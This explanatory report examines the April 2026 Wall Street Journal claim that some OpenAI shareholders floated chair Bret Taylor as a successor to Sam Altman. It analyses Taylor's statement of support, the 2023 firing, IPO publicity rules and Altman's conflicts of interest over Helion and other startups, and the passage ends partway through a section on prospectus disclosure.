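# Bret Taylor as a possible successor to Sam Altman at OpenAI, and his public backing of Altman, April 2026

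## OpenAI, Sam Altman and Bret Taylor before April 2026

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, one of its founders, is its chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chairs its board. In mid-April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI shareholders privately doubted whether Altman should lead the company through a stock market listing, and had floated Taylor as a successor. Taylor responded with a statement backing Altman. OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023 and agreed within days to take him back. Taylor became chair as part of that agreement.

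OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a still-theoretical kind of AI that could do most tasks as well as people or better, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. Investors could put billions of dollars into the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled it, and their first duty was to the mission.

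A chief executive sets a company's strategy, picks its senior managers and answers for its results. The board of directors appoints, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive. The chair leads the board but does not run the company day to day. In an interview with Robison (2024), *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, Taylor described the chair's job as "really not around day-to-day operations but governance". In most companies, shareholders elect the directors. At OpenAI the nonprofit chooses them, so a shareholder who wants a new chief executive has to persuade directors whom shareholders did not elect.

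### The firing and return of November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman was one, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company and its president, was chair. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

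On Friday 17 November those four removed Altman. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, they wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and called her "uniquely qualified for the role". By the following Wednesday, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, had replaced her.

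The board's plan failed over a weekend. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Brockman resigned in protest. Late on Sunday Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, said it would put Altman and Brockman in charge of an in-house AI research team. On Monday 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. The threat was serious because Microsoft was ready to hire them too. Investors also pressed for his return; *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an "unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors". The directors had the authority to dismiss a chief executive, but they had no way to keep the staff, and little of the company would have been left without them.

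Sutskever changed sides that Monday and signed the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

Early on Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new initial board of Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, leaving D'Angelo as the only director from the board that had fired Altman. Fortune (2023) reported Altman's formal reinstatement on 29 November, though he did not regain his board seat at first. Taylor, who was preparing to launch his own AI company at the time, told Robison that he took the post because he had been "pretty anxious over the course of that weekend that the mission was at risk".

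Altman raised the subject of succession himself when he returned as chief executive. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* contains messages to staff from both Altman and Taylor. In his message, Altman named more than a dozen senior colleagues who were, he wrote, "clearly ready to run the company without me". He added that one test of a chief executive is how well that person trains possible successors.

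The reasons for the firing came out more slowly. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports what several of the people involved told jurors in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than any single thing. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected this description under questioning and said he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

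### The review and the promised safeguards

On his first day as chair, Taylor promised the staff a larger and more varied board, better governance, and an independent review of what had happened. He and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents.

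OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

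This finding is narrower than an acquittal, since it means the directors were free either to fire Altman or to keep him. WilmerHale also found that the public statement of 17 November accurately gave the old board's reasons, which establishes what the directors believed but not whether they were right. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust". Toner's later testimony is consistent with that, since directors would be expected to lose trust in a chief executive whose honesty they doubted. The public cannot learn much more because OpenAI released only a summary of the report. It also matters that both members of the committee that commissioned the review had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. The committee went on to recommend that the full board endorse his rehiring.

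Two years before his statement of April 2026, Taylor said the board had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

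The board also announced new governance guidelines, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for staff and contractors, and more committees, including one to oversee the mission. It strengthened OpenAI's policy on conflicts of interest, situations in which someone making a decision for the company could personally gain from it. Altman's investments in other companies would later test that policy.

### The restructuring of October 2025

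On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganisation, which Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The Foundation still controls the business and appoints its directors.

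The reorganisation also gave every investor in the business ordinary shares, which rise and fall with its value. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation initially held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. After Summers resigned in November 2025, the Foundation's board consisted of Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and three later members: the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. All except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. Simo had by then moved from the board to management, as head of OpenAI's applications.

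### Spring 2026

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion in a funding round that valued the company at $852 billion including the new money, up from about $500 billion in January. The company reported revenue of $2 billion a month and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Most of the capital came from Amazon, which committed $50 billion, and from Nvidia and SoftBank, which committed $30 billion each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon would owe $35 billion of its commitment only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone.

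The plan to go public was at this stage a matter of press reports, and the company had named no date. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026, had begun informal talks with banks and wanted to list before its rival Anthropic. In early April Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the target for both companies. (OpenAI did make a confidential filing in June, but Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, as Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported.)

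Anthropic, founded by seven former OpenAI leaders, had become the more urgent problem. Its annualised revenue (current sales projected over a year) more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, mostly because of demand for its coding tools. OpenAI's was $25 billion in February. These figures come from *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (The Irish Times, 2026), a Financial Times report from 14 April. The two companies book revenue differently, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic was overstating its total by roughly $8 billion. By her estimate, OpenAI would still have been slightly ahead, but Anthropic was growing far faster.

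Some of OpenAI's backers were uneasy. One early investor, whom the Financial Times did not name, called OpenAI "a deeply unfocused company". Another, who held stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that buying into OpenAI's March round made sense only if one assumed it would go public at $1.2 trillion or more, about 40% above its latest valuation. Anthropic, most recently valued at $380 billion, looked like the cheaper bet. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, replied that the idea that investors were unsupportive "defies the facts", since the round had drawn more money than the company had sought. Both accounts can be true, since new money was plentiful even as some existing shareholders worried about what their shares would fetch.

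An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares usually trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, the company first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Most of that document is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its significant lawsuits and its management. The investment banks that run the sale gauge demand from large investors and recommend a price, and the company sets it. After the IPO, the company must publish its accounts every quarter.

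Early investors often treat an IPO as their exit, a chance to turn paper gains into cash, but they can rarely sell on the first day. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that most large IPOs consist only of new shares sold by the company, and that existing holders commonly sign a lock-up agreement, a promise not to sell for typically 180 days. Their proceeds therefore depend less on the opening price than on the price about six months later. If OpenAI listed at its March valuation, a 10% fall over that period would cost a fund with a 0.1% stake about $85 million.

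This is why the choice of chief executive matters to people who already hold shares. The chief executive presents the company to large funds before the sale and defends its results afterwards, while early holders cannot yet sell. The choice was more delicate at OpenAI than at most companies because it did not expect to make a profit until 2030, and HSBC projected that it would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by then. Anyone buying the shares would be paying for a forecast and would have to trust the person who gave it. Replacing that person shortly before a listing also has a drawback, since buyers would have to judge a newcomer with no record in the job.

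Altman had said that he was not thrilled about running a public company. The management around him was also changing. On 3 April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026), the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, moved to leading special projects, and two other top executives, including Simo, went on leave for health reasons. Boards looking for an internal successor usually start with executives at that level, and OpenAI now had fewer of them to consider.

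## What was reported and what Taylor said

The Wall Street Journal published the April report, by Berber Jin and Kate Clark, on 16 April 2026, two days after the Financial Times described unease among OpenAI's backers. Its headline was *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line Between OpenAI's Interests and His Own*. The House Oversight Committee (2026) gave the title, date and authors in a letter to Altman three weeks later. The report covered Altman's private investments, particularly his efforts to bring OpenAI into deals with two companies in which he or his family held stakes, the nuclear fusion developer Helion and the rocket maker Stoke Space. It discussed a successor in one sentence, which appeared between two sentences expressing support for Altman.

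### The succession claim

Jin and Clark wrote that OpenAI's leaders and largest investors said they supported Altman and credited him with the company's success. They then reported, citing "people familiar with the matter", that some shareholders privately doubted that he was the right person to take OpenAI "through the turbulence of going public" and had floated Taylor as "a potential successor". Taylor's statement came next, followed by a remark Altman had made on a podcast in December 2025: "Am I excited to be a public-company CEO? Zero percent."

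OpenAI's leaders and largest investors were willing to have the Journal print their support as their position. The doubts came from at least two unnamed people, who described what shareholders had been saying in private. Jin and Clark did not write that these people were shareholders, so they may have been employees, directors, bankers or advisers who had heard about the conversations secondhand. A newspaper like the Journal normally knows who its anonymous sources are and how they would know what they claim, which makes the report of doubts more reliable than rumour, but nobody outside the paper can check it.

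The Financial Times article gives some indirect support to the claim that some people wanted Taylor to replace Altman, since investors who called OpenAI unfocused or thought its shares overpriced might well have had doubts about Altman. But their complaints were about strategy and price, so they do not corroborate the claim.

OpenAI's shareholders include current and former employees as well as investors, so a doubting shareholder could have been a fund with billions of dollars at stake or a former engineer with a small holding. If the largest investors did support Altman, the doubters were presumably among the smaller holders. This assumes that the large investors told reporters what they really thought.

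Jin and Clark did not report how many shareholders had doubts, how much of the company they owned, or whether anyone had taken the idea to Taylor or another director. "Floated" could describe anything from gossip between two former employees to a coordinated effort by funds that owned a tenth of the company. The board would have to deal with such an effort before a listing.

Jin and Clark also gave no reason in that sentence for the doubts beyond the strain of going public. The rest of the article includes several possible reasons. Most of it is about the investments, so a reader would naturally assume that they were the cause. Shortly before the succession claim, Jin and Clark also noted that Altman had handed over many of his managerial duties, that OpenAI was losing its lead, and that it had rolled back projects he had championed, including the video app Sora. His "zero percent" remark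 could have worried a shareholder too. Jin and Clark did not attribute any of these concerns to the shareholders who had suggested Taylor.

### Taylor's statement

The Journal printed one sentence of reply from Taylor, and Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) reproduced it in full the next day. Taylor said he had "the good fortune to see every day" why Altman was "so uniquely qualified to be leading this company", adding "as we move into our next chapters".

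People seldom use "uniquely qualified" in its literal sense, which here would mean that nobody else, including Taylor, is as well qualified as Altman. OpenAI's board had used the same phrase to describe Mira Murati when it made her interim chief executive in November 2023, and she held the post for only a few days.

Taylor's phrase "to be leading" describes a job Altman was already doing, and "as we move into our next chapters" extends it into the future without saying for how long. Taylor did not say that Altman would lead OpenAI through an IPO, the point the shareholders had reportedly questioned. An IPO would be an obvious "next chapter", but so would a new product line or another funding round.

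Taylor also spoke for himself in April 2026. His statement begins with "I" and does not mention a vote, a discussion among directors or the board's confidence. In March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board, Taylor had said publicly that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The directors may have been just as united in 2026, but the statement is not evidence that they were.

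Taylor did not deny that shareholders had doubts or that they had mentioned him. He may not have known, and he could hardly deny conversations he was not part of. He also did not mention Altman's investments, although the article was about them. The Journal had already estimated in 2024, as Quartz reported, that Altman's holdings in hundreds of startups were worth at least $2.8 billion, and had raised questions about conflicts with OpenAI's deals.

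Taylor did not rule himself out as Altman's successor. On the day Altman was formally reinstated in 2023, however, Taylor (2023) had posted that he already had "a full plate of commitments" and that, once the board had finished its transitional work, "I intend to step away". By March 2024 he was less definite. At a dinner that Fortune (2024) hosted, he confirmed that his time as chair would be temporary but gave no end date, saying only that OpenAI should first be in a "stable state". He was still chair more than two years later. His earlier remarks show that he was willing to say publicly that he did not intend to keep a role, but they were about the chair's post, so they do not show how he would have answered an offer of Altman's job.

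The Journal did not publish what its reporters had asked Taylor. It placed his statement straight after the succession claim, so the statement looks like an answer to that claim. Business Today put the same words one paragraph before the claim, as an example of the support Altman had, and there they look like a general endorsement. Reporters preparing a long article about a chief executive's investments would normally send the company questions covering all of it. Taylor may have written one sentence in response to all the questions, or a longer statement from which the Journal took a line. In either case, his silence about his own ambitions would mean much less than if someone had asked him directly whether he wanted the job.

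### What he may have meant

The simplest explanation is that Taylor meant what he said in support of Altman. He had defended Altman's return since 2023, led the board that rehired him, and put his name to the restructuring Altman wanted. In May 2026 he sided with Altman again, testifying in court that Altman had been "forthright" about his outside interests, the Journal reported. People choose their words more carefully in court than in a press statement. But Taylor could believe that Altman had disclosed his investments properly and still wonder whether he was the right person to run a listed company.

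The statement may also have been routine. A board that has not decided to replace its chief executive has good reason to support him in public, whatever individual directors think. If Taylor had declined to comment, the press would have focused on his refusal, and the news would have reached employees who had threatened to quit over Altman's removal less than three years earlier. A chair with serious private doubts would probably have said much the same thing, so the statement rules out little more than an open break between Taylor and Altman in April 2026.

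Taylor may also have wanted to end speculation about himself. Shareholders had reportedly named him as a possible replacement for Altman, so a director with no personal interest in the matter would have been a more independent witness to Altman's abilities. But Taylor was the obvious person to quash talk of his own succession. His wording counts against this explanation, because a plain "I am not a candidate" would have been more effective. He could have avoided saying that because a denial would have confirmed that the question was open and given news outlets a headline.

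These motives can coexist, and all three would produce roughly the same sentence, so a closer reading of Taylor's words will not distinguish them, but other evidence could. The Journal's questions and Taylor's full reply would show whether he avoided the subject of succession or was never asked about it. Board minutes from that spring would show whether the directors discussed replacing Altman and whether they had a succession plan that named candidates. The most useful evidence would be whether a shareholder approached Taylor and how he answered. If he told a large investor in private that he would not take the job, the sincere reading becomes much more likely. If he listened and kept the conversation to himself, the statement looks more like a temporary position. None of this evidence is public, and the April report is consistent with no shareholder having approached him.

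### The rules on publicity before an offering

US securities law limits what companies can safely say in public before they list. Section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933 prohibits anyone from offering a company's shares before the company has filed a registration statement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the SEC and the courts treat as an "offer" any oral or written communication meant to stimulate market interest in a planned offering or in the company itself. Lawyers call a breach of these rules "gun-jumping". The issue could arise if the chair of a company preparing an IPO publicly praises its chief executive.

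Rule 163A provides a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a company's communication does not count as an illegal early offer. The rule, which LegalFix's *§ 230.163A* reproduces, applies to communications by a company or on its behalf more than 30 days before it files. The communications must not refer to the offering, and the company must take reasonable steps to prevent their further distribution during the 30 days before filing.

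Taylor's sentence appears to meet the conditions on timing and content. He did not mention an offering, and OpenAI sent nothing to the SEC for more than seven weeks afterwards. Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) covered the preliminary paperwork on 9 June. That paperwork was a confidential draft, and the 30 days are counted back from the later public filing, so the margin is even wider.

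If Taylor had answered the shareholders' reported doubt by saying that Altman was the right person to take OpenAI public, he would have referred to the offering, and the company could not have relied on Rule 163A. It might have had another defence, but a cautious lawyer would advise against such a statement even if the board fully supported Altman. The vagueness of "next chapters" is therefore weak evidence of any reluctance about Altman.

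Nothing on the record shows that Taylor or his advisers had the rule in mind, and even if they did, it would explain only one of his omissions. He could have said that the board had full confidence in Altman, or that he did not want the job himself, without mentioning an offering. Rule 163B, the subject of Pillsbury's note, also lets companies discuss a possible offering with big institutional investors before they file, so OpenAI could have talked privately to any large fund that was worried about who would lead the listing.

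The SEC has since moved towards loosening these restrictions, which were in force when Taylor spoke. On 26 May its chairman, Paul Atkins, said at Stanford University that he would welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules, which Insurance Journal (2026) noted were more than 20 years old. *Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization* (2026) reports that he had asked the agency's staff for recommendations on the whole IPO process.

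### How the story changed in retelling

Other outlets summarised the April report within days, and some changed its content, most misleadingly about who has power over Altman's job. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Investors Aren’t Sure Sam Altman Is the Guy* opened with the claim that OpenAI's shareholders had "fired Sam Altman once before" and were thinking of doing it again. The board fired him, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press the next day. Many investors opposed the dismissal and pressed for his return. Shareholders did not have the power to fire him in 2023 and had not acquired it since.

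Gizmodo also wrote that the board was "reportedly looking elsewhere" for a chief executive. The Journal had not reported a search or any doubts among the directors about Altman's position. Two weeks after the April report, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that there was "little chance of another dramatic termination", but suggested that directors might nudge Altman over the company's spending.

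Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO* mistakenly described Taylor as the chairman of Salesforce, where he had been co-chief executive, and left out that he chaired OpenAI. Its readers would have thought Altman was being praised by an outside executive who might replace him, rather than by the head of the board that would have to make that decision.

Later accounts also made Taylor sound like a stronger candidate. Jin and Clark had called him "a potential successor", with no ranking and no list of rivals. Gizmodo called him "the current favorite". Developments Today's *OpenAI’s next debate is no longer just about models* then described him as "a favored alternative", citing the Journal's report as summarized by Gizmodo. It also repeated Gizmodo's suggestion that Taylor appealed because he concentrated on one role at a time. That argument was Gizmodo's own,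 not a shareholder's, and it is strange because Taylor was running Sierra, the AI company he had co-founded, while he chaired OpenAI.

Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026) reported that shareholders "privately discussed" whether Taylor should take over. This suggests they talked to one another, while the Journal's wording could also mean that several shareholders had the same thought separately. The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company* quoted Taylor accurately but called the doubts "internal pushback", which is correct only if the shareholders were employees.

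Two outlets altered quotations in ways that affect the question of succession. Oninvest's AI-translated page quotes Taylor as praising Altman's fitness to lead OpenAI "through the next stage of its development". Taylor did not use those words, which turn his description of the present into something close to a promise that Altman would stay for that next stage. Altman said he was "zero percent" excited about running a public company, but Wallstreetcn quoted him as saying "I have no expectation of being a CEO of a public company". That wording suggests he planned to leave before the listing.

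The House Oversight Committee also made an error. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote in his letter of 8 May that the board had asked Altman to step down in 2023 "due to" how little it knew about his investments. The Journal had reported only that potential conflicts contributed to his removal, and the directors had dismissed him without asking him to resign. Comer gave OpenAI until 22 May to provide a briefing and its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. His letter was about the investments, and he did not mention Taylor or a change of chief executive.

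## Why Altman's leadership was in doubt

Altman himself relayed the clearest investor complaint on record about his position. Fortune (2024) reported that at a meeting in September 2024, he and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said investors were concerned that he held no shares in OpenAI. Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed whether giving Altman shares would benefit the company and its mission. Altman had a personal interest in the matter, since the obvious remedy was a grant that could have made him one of the richest people in the world.

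The shareholders who suggested Taylor are on record doubting only whether Altman should lead OpenAI through a stock market listing. Reporters, witnesses and public officials raised the other doubts, about his investments, his honesty, how he ran the company, and whether he wanted to run a listed company at all. Some of the most detailed evidence came out in court in May, too late to have influenced anyone in April.

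### Altman's pay and investments

Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI. In 2024 he earned $65,638, plus $48,036 in other compensation, a category for items such as benefits, according to OpenAI's annual nonprofit tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Taylor, the board's chair, earned more than Altman that year, receiving $140,000 for an average of five hours a week as a director. Altman has said that he gets "whatever the minimum for health insurance is", according to Fortune (2024). His employees have a much larger financial stake in the company's share price. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that this was the highest average of any tech startup in history.

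Altman's fortune is in companies other than OpenAI. He has stakes in hundreds of startups, a portfolio he began building while he ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies. Some of those startups later did business with OpenAI. Each deal gave him a conflict of interest, whether or not he acted on it, because he led OpenAI and owned part of the startup.

The size of these holdings became public on 12 May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk lost the case six days later, according to Fortune. His lawyer, Steven Molo, had shown the court a list of nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI and the value of Altman's stake in each at the end of 2025. The stakes totaled more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The table gives the largest holdings and two others that came up in court.

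| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion | Agreements on future power in 2024 and March 2026 |
| Stripe | Payments software | $633 million | Payment services |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Research partnership |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit | Online forums | Over $600 million when it listed in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | Content deal in May 2024 |

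The temptation depends more on the size of Altman's stake than on the size of the contract. Cerebras won by far the largest contract of the five, but a sixfold rise in its shares would have earned Altman only about $16 million, less than he would have gained from a 1% rise in Helion's value.

Boards of listed companies usually restrict a chief executive's outside investments and give much of the executive's pay in shares, so that the executive gains when shareholders do. Shares would give Altman a reason to care about OpenAI's share price, but they would not cancel a conflict of interest. Suppose OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $100 million. An executive who owned 30% of the supplier and 1% of OpenAI would gain about $30 million and lose about $1 million. The gain and loss would balance only if he owned the same percentage of both companies. To remove the conflict, a board would have to get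 him to sell the outside stake or have someone else make the decision.

### Helion

Helion, a company in Everett, Washington, is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. It has no revenue. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on Helion's talks with OpenAI in March, no private company had yet generated more energy from fusion than the process consumed.

The Journal reports that Altman first invested in Helion in 2014, though he testified that it was in 2015, the year he became chairman of its board. In 2021 he invested $375 million, three-quarters of a $500 million funding round. Under cross-examination he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of the company, a stake that GeekWire valued at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. That is about two-fifths of his net worth, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion.

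Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. OpenAI and Helion signed a first agreement on future energy in 2024. Altman also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his own staff, according to the April report.

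Altman's later proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion drew the most attention. Helion had fallen behind on its promises of a breakthrough, was running low on cash and hoped to raise about $1 billion. Altman proposed that OpenAI put in roughly half, at a price that would have valued Helion at about $35 billion. Investors had valued it at $5.4 billion in January 2025.

A stake worth $100 million at the $5.4 billion valuation would be worth about $648 million at $35 billion (100 × 35 ÷ 5.4). This ignores dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentages when a company issues new shares. Dilution from the $1 billion round alone would have reduced the result to no less than about $630 million. By the same calculation, Altman's $1.65 billion would become $10.7 billion, a gain of about $9 billion.

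The gain would have been on paper, since nobody can quickly sell a third of a private company at the price of its latest funding round. But a higher paper value can help an owner borrow against the shares. The Journal reported that Altman had pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit at JPMorgan, which he used to make further investments. It is not public whether his Helion shares were part of the collateral.

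OpenAI declined to invest the $500 million, which would have bought it about 1.4% of Helion. Helion then lowered its fundraising target to $250 million at a $15 billion valuation. At that valuation, the hypothetical $100 million stake would be worth about $278 million, and OpenAI's 1.4% would have been worth about $214 million, less than half of what Altman had proposed paying. A large investment from OpenAI might have persuaded others to value Helion more highly, but the price Helion sought without it suggests that the staff who had doubts were right to question the terms.

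Altman's stake gained value anyway. According to the April report, Thrive Capital, an OpenAI investor with close ties to Altman, was likely to lead the smaller round. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* that Thrive invested in June at a valuation of $15.5 billion. The article is hostile in tone (its title begins, roughly, "Altman's private cash machine exposed"), but it draws on a second Journal investigation, which put Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more. If the stake had grown in proportion to the valuation, it would have been worth about $4.7 billion, so dilution may account for some of the difference.

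In March 2026, OpenAI and Helion also agreed that OpenAI could buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. That is a thousand times the 50 megawatts Helion had promised Microsoft in 2023. Axios had reported that the companies were discussing an initial 12.5% share of Helion's production, equivalent to 5 gigawatts by 2030. They still had many conditions to settle, including a site.

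The agreement arguably makes commercial sense, because OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity and a right to buy power costs little if it carries no obligation. Google has made similar deals, including one for 200 megawatts from Helion's rival Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Altman told the court that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion. But Helion has cited the contract to prospective investors, so the agreement could raise the value of Altman's shares even if the plants never work.

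### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

Stoke Space, also in Washington state, is developing rockets to compete with Musk's SpaceX. In the summer of 2025 Altman approached the company about OpenAI buying it or taking a controlling stake, with the idea of building data centres in orbit. The Journal first reported that Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the couple's family office. In February 2026 Altman called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous" at a summit in New Delhi, which surprised some people involved in the talks. People close to OpenAI told the Journal that the talks were no longer active.

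The conflict at Merge Labs was different because Altman owns no shares in the company. He helped set it up and sits on its board. Merge is developing brain-computer interfaces in competition with Musk's Neuralink, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge and would collaborate with it on AI. Altman would not profit directly if OpenAI paid too much, but he might still favour a company he had helped to found, and his seat on Merge's board meant he owed loyalty to both companies.

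### How far the safeguards reached

Altman's main defence was that he had recused himself, meaning he had stepped out of a decision in which he had a personal interest. He told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies made their 2024 agreement, and that he had not signed it. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

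By that definition Altman could still suggest a deal, argue for it and choose when to raise it. The employees who assessed the $500 million proposal knew it came from their chief executive. Some doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some avoided the internal Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages would end up in court. Employees can't review a deal well if they are afraid to write down their objections, even if they reach a sound conclusion. OpenAI did turn Altman down, which is the best evidence that the safeguards worked, but the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said who made the decision and why.

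Recusal could not have resolved the conflict in Altman's approach to SoftBank, because OpenAI had no decision to make about whether SoftBank invested in Helion. Altman was asking a favour for his own company from an investor with which OpenAI was negotiating. SoftBank might have agreed in order to please him, or he might have accepted worse terms for OpenAI in return. Nobody has shown that either happened. But SoftBank and Thrive have both invested in OpenAI and Helion, so their support for Altman at OpenAI would not be wholly independent of his other interests.

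Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" when he led negotiations with Reddit, a company in which he held a large stake. Altman replied that the deal, which GeekWire put at $200 million, came out of mediation after Reddit and OpenAI had faced a possible legal fight. He said the directors wanted him involved because he knew the most about it, that other people were in the room with him, and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", which stretches the word, since he was negotiating. He was describing a different safeguard, approval by directors with no stake in the deal. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's incorporation, also recognises that safeguard.

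Approval of that kind works only if the directors know about the executive's interests. Some of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 felt they knew too little about his startups to judge how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. The new board created an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers, and tightened the conflict policy. On its tax return for 2024, OpenAI reported that it had a written policy, required annual disclosure of interests and regularly enforced compliance. But Altman signed the return, and it covers the nonprofit, not the business that makes the deals. Taylor's testimony that Altman had been "forthright" is better evidence that the directors were informed.

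OpenAI has never published the details of the policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman must report his husband's investments, whether he may propose a deal that he is barred from approving, or whether anyone reviews his requests to OpenAI's own investors. Nor is it clear who takes over when he steps aside from a decision. The House Oversight Committee, citing evidence from the trial, noted that Brockman, OpenAI's president, owned part of Altman's family fund and held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed. If Brockman took Altman's place in such a decision, he could have a conflict of his own. There is no public evidence that he did so in decisions about Helion.

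Helion's spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI, and had left Helion's board in March to let the companies explore partnerships. He therefore no longer owed duties to both companies as a director. But he kept his Helion shares, and he testified that securing energy and computing power took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI.

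### What a prospectus would reveal

If OpenAI went public, it would have to disclose some of what it now keeps secret. Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, has long required a company filing to go public to describe its related-party transactions, which are deals between the company and an insider or a business in which an insider has a stake. Insiders include directors, executive officers, owners of more than 5% of the shares, and the close family of any of these people. The rule covers deals worth more than $120,000 in which the insider has a material interest, and a first-time filer must go back about three years. The company has to name the insider, explain the interest and, where it can, give the dollar value of both the deal and the insider's share of it. It must also describe how it approves such deals, so OpenAI would have to at least outline its unpublished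 policy.

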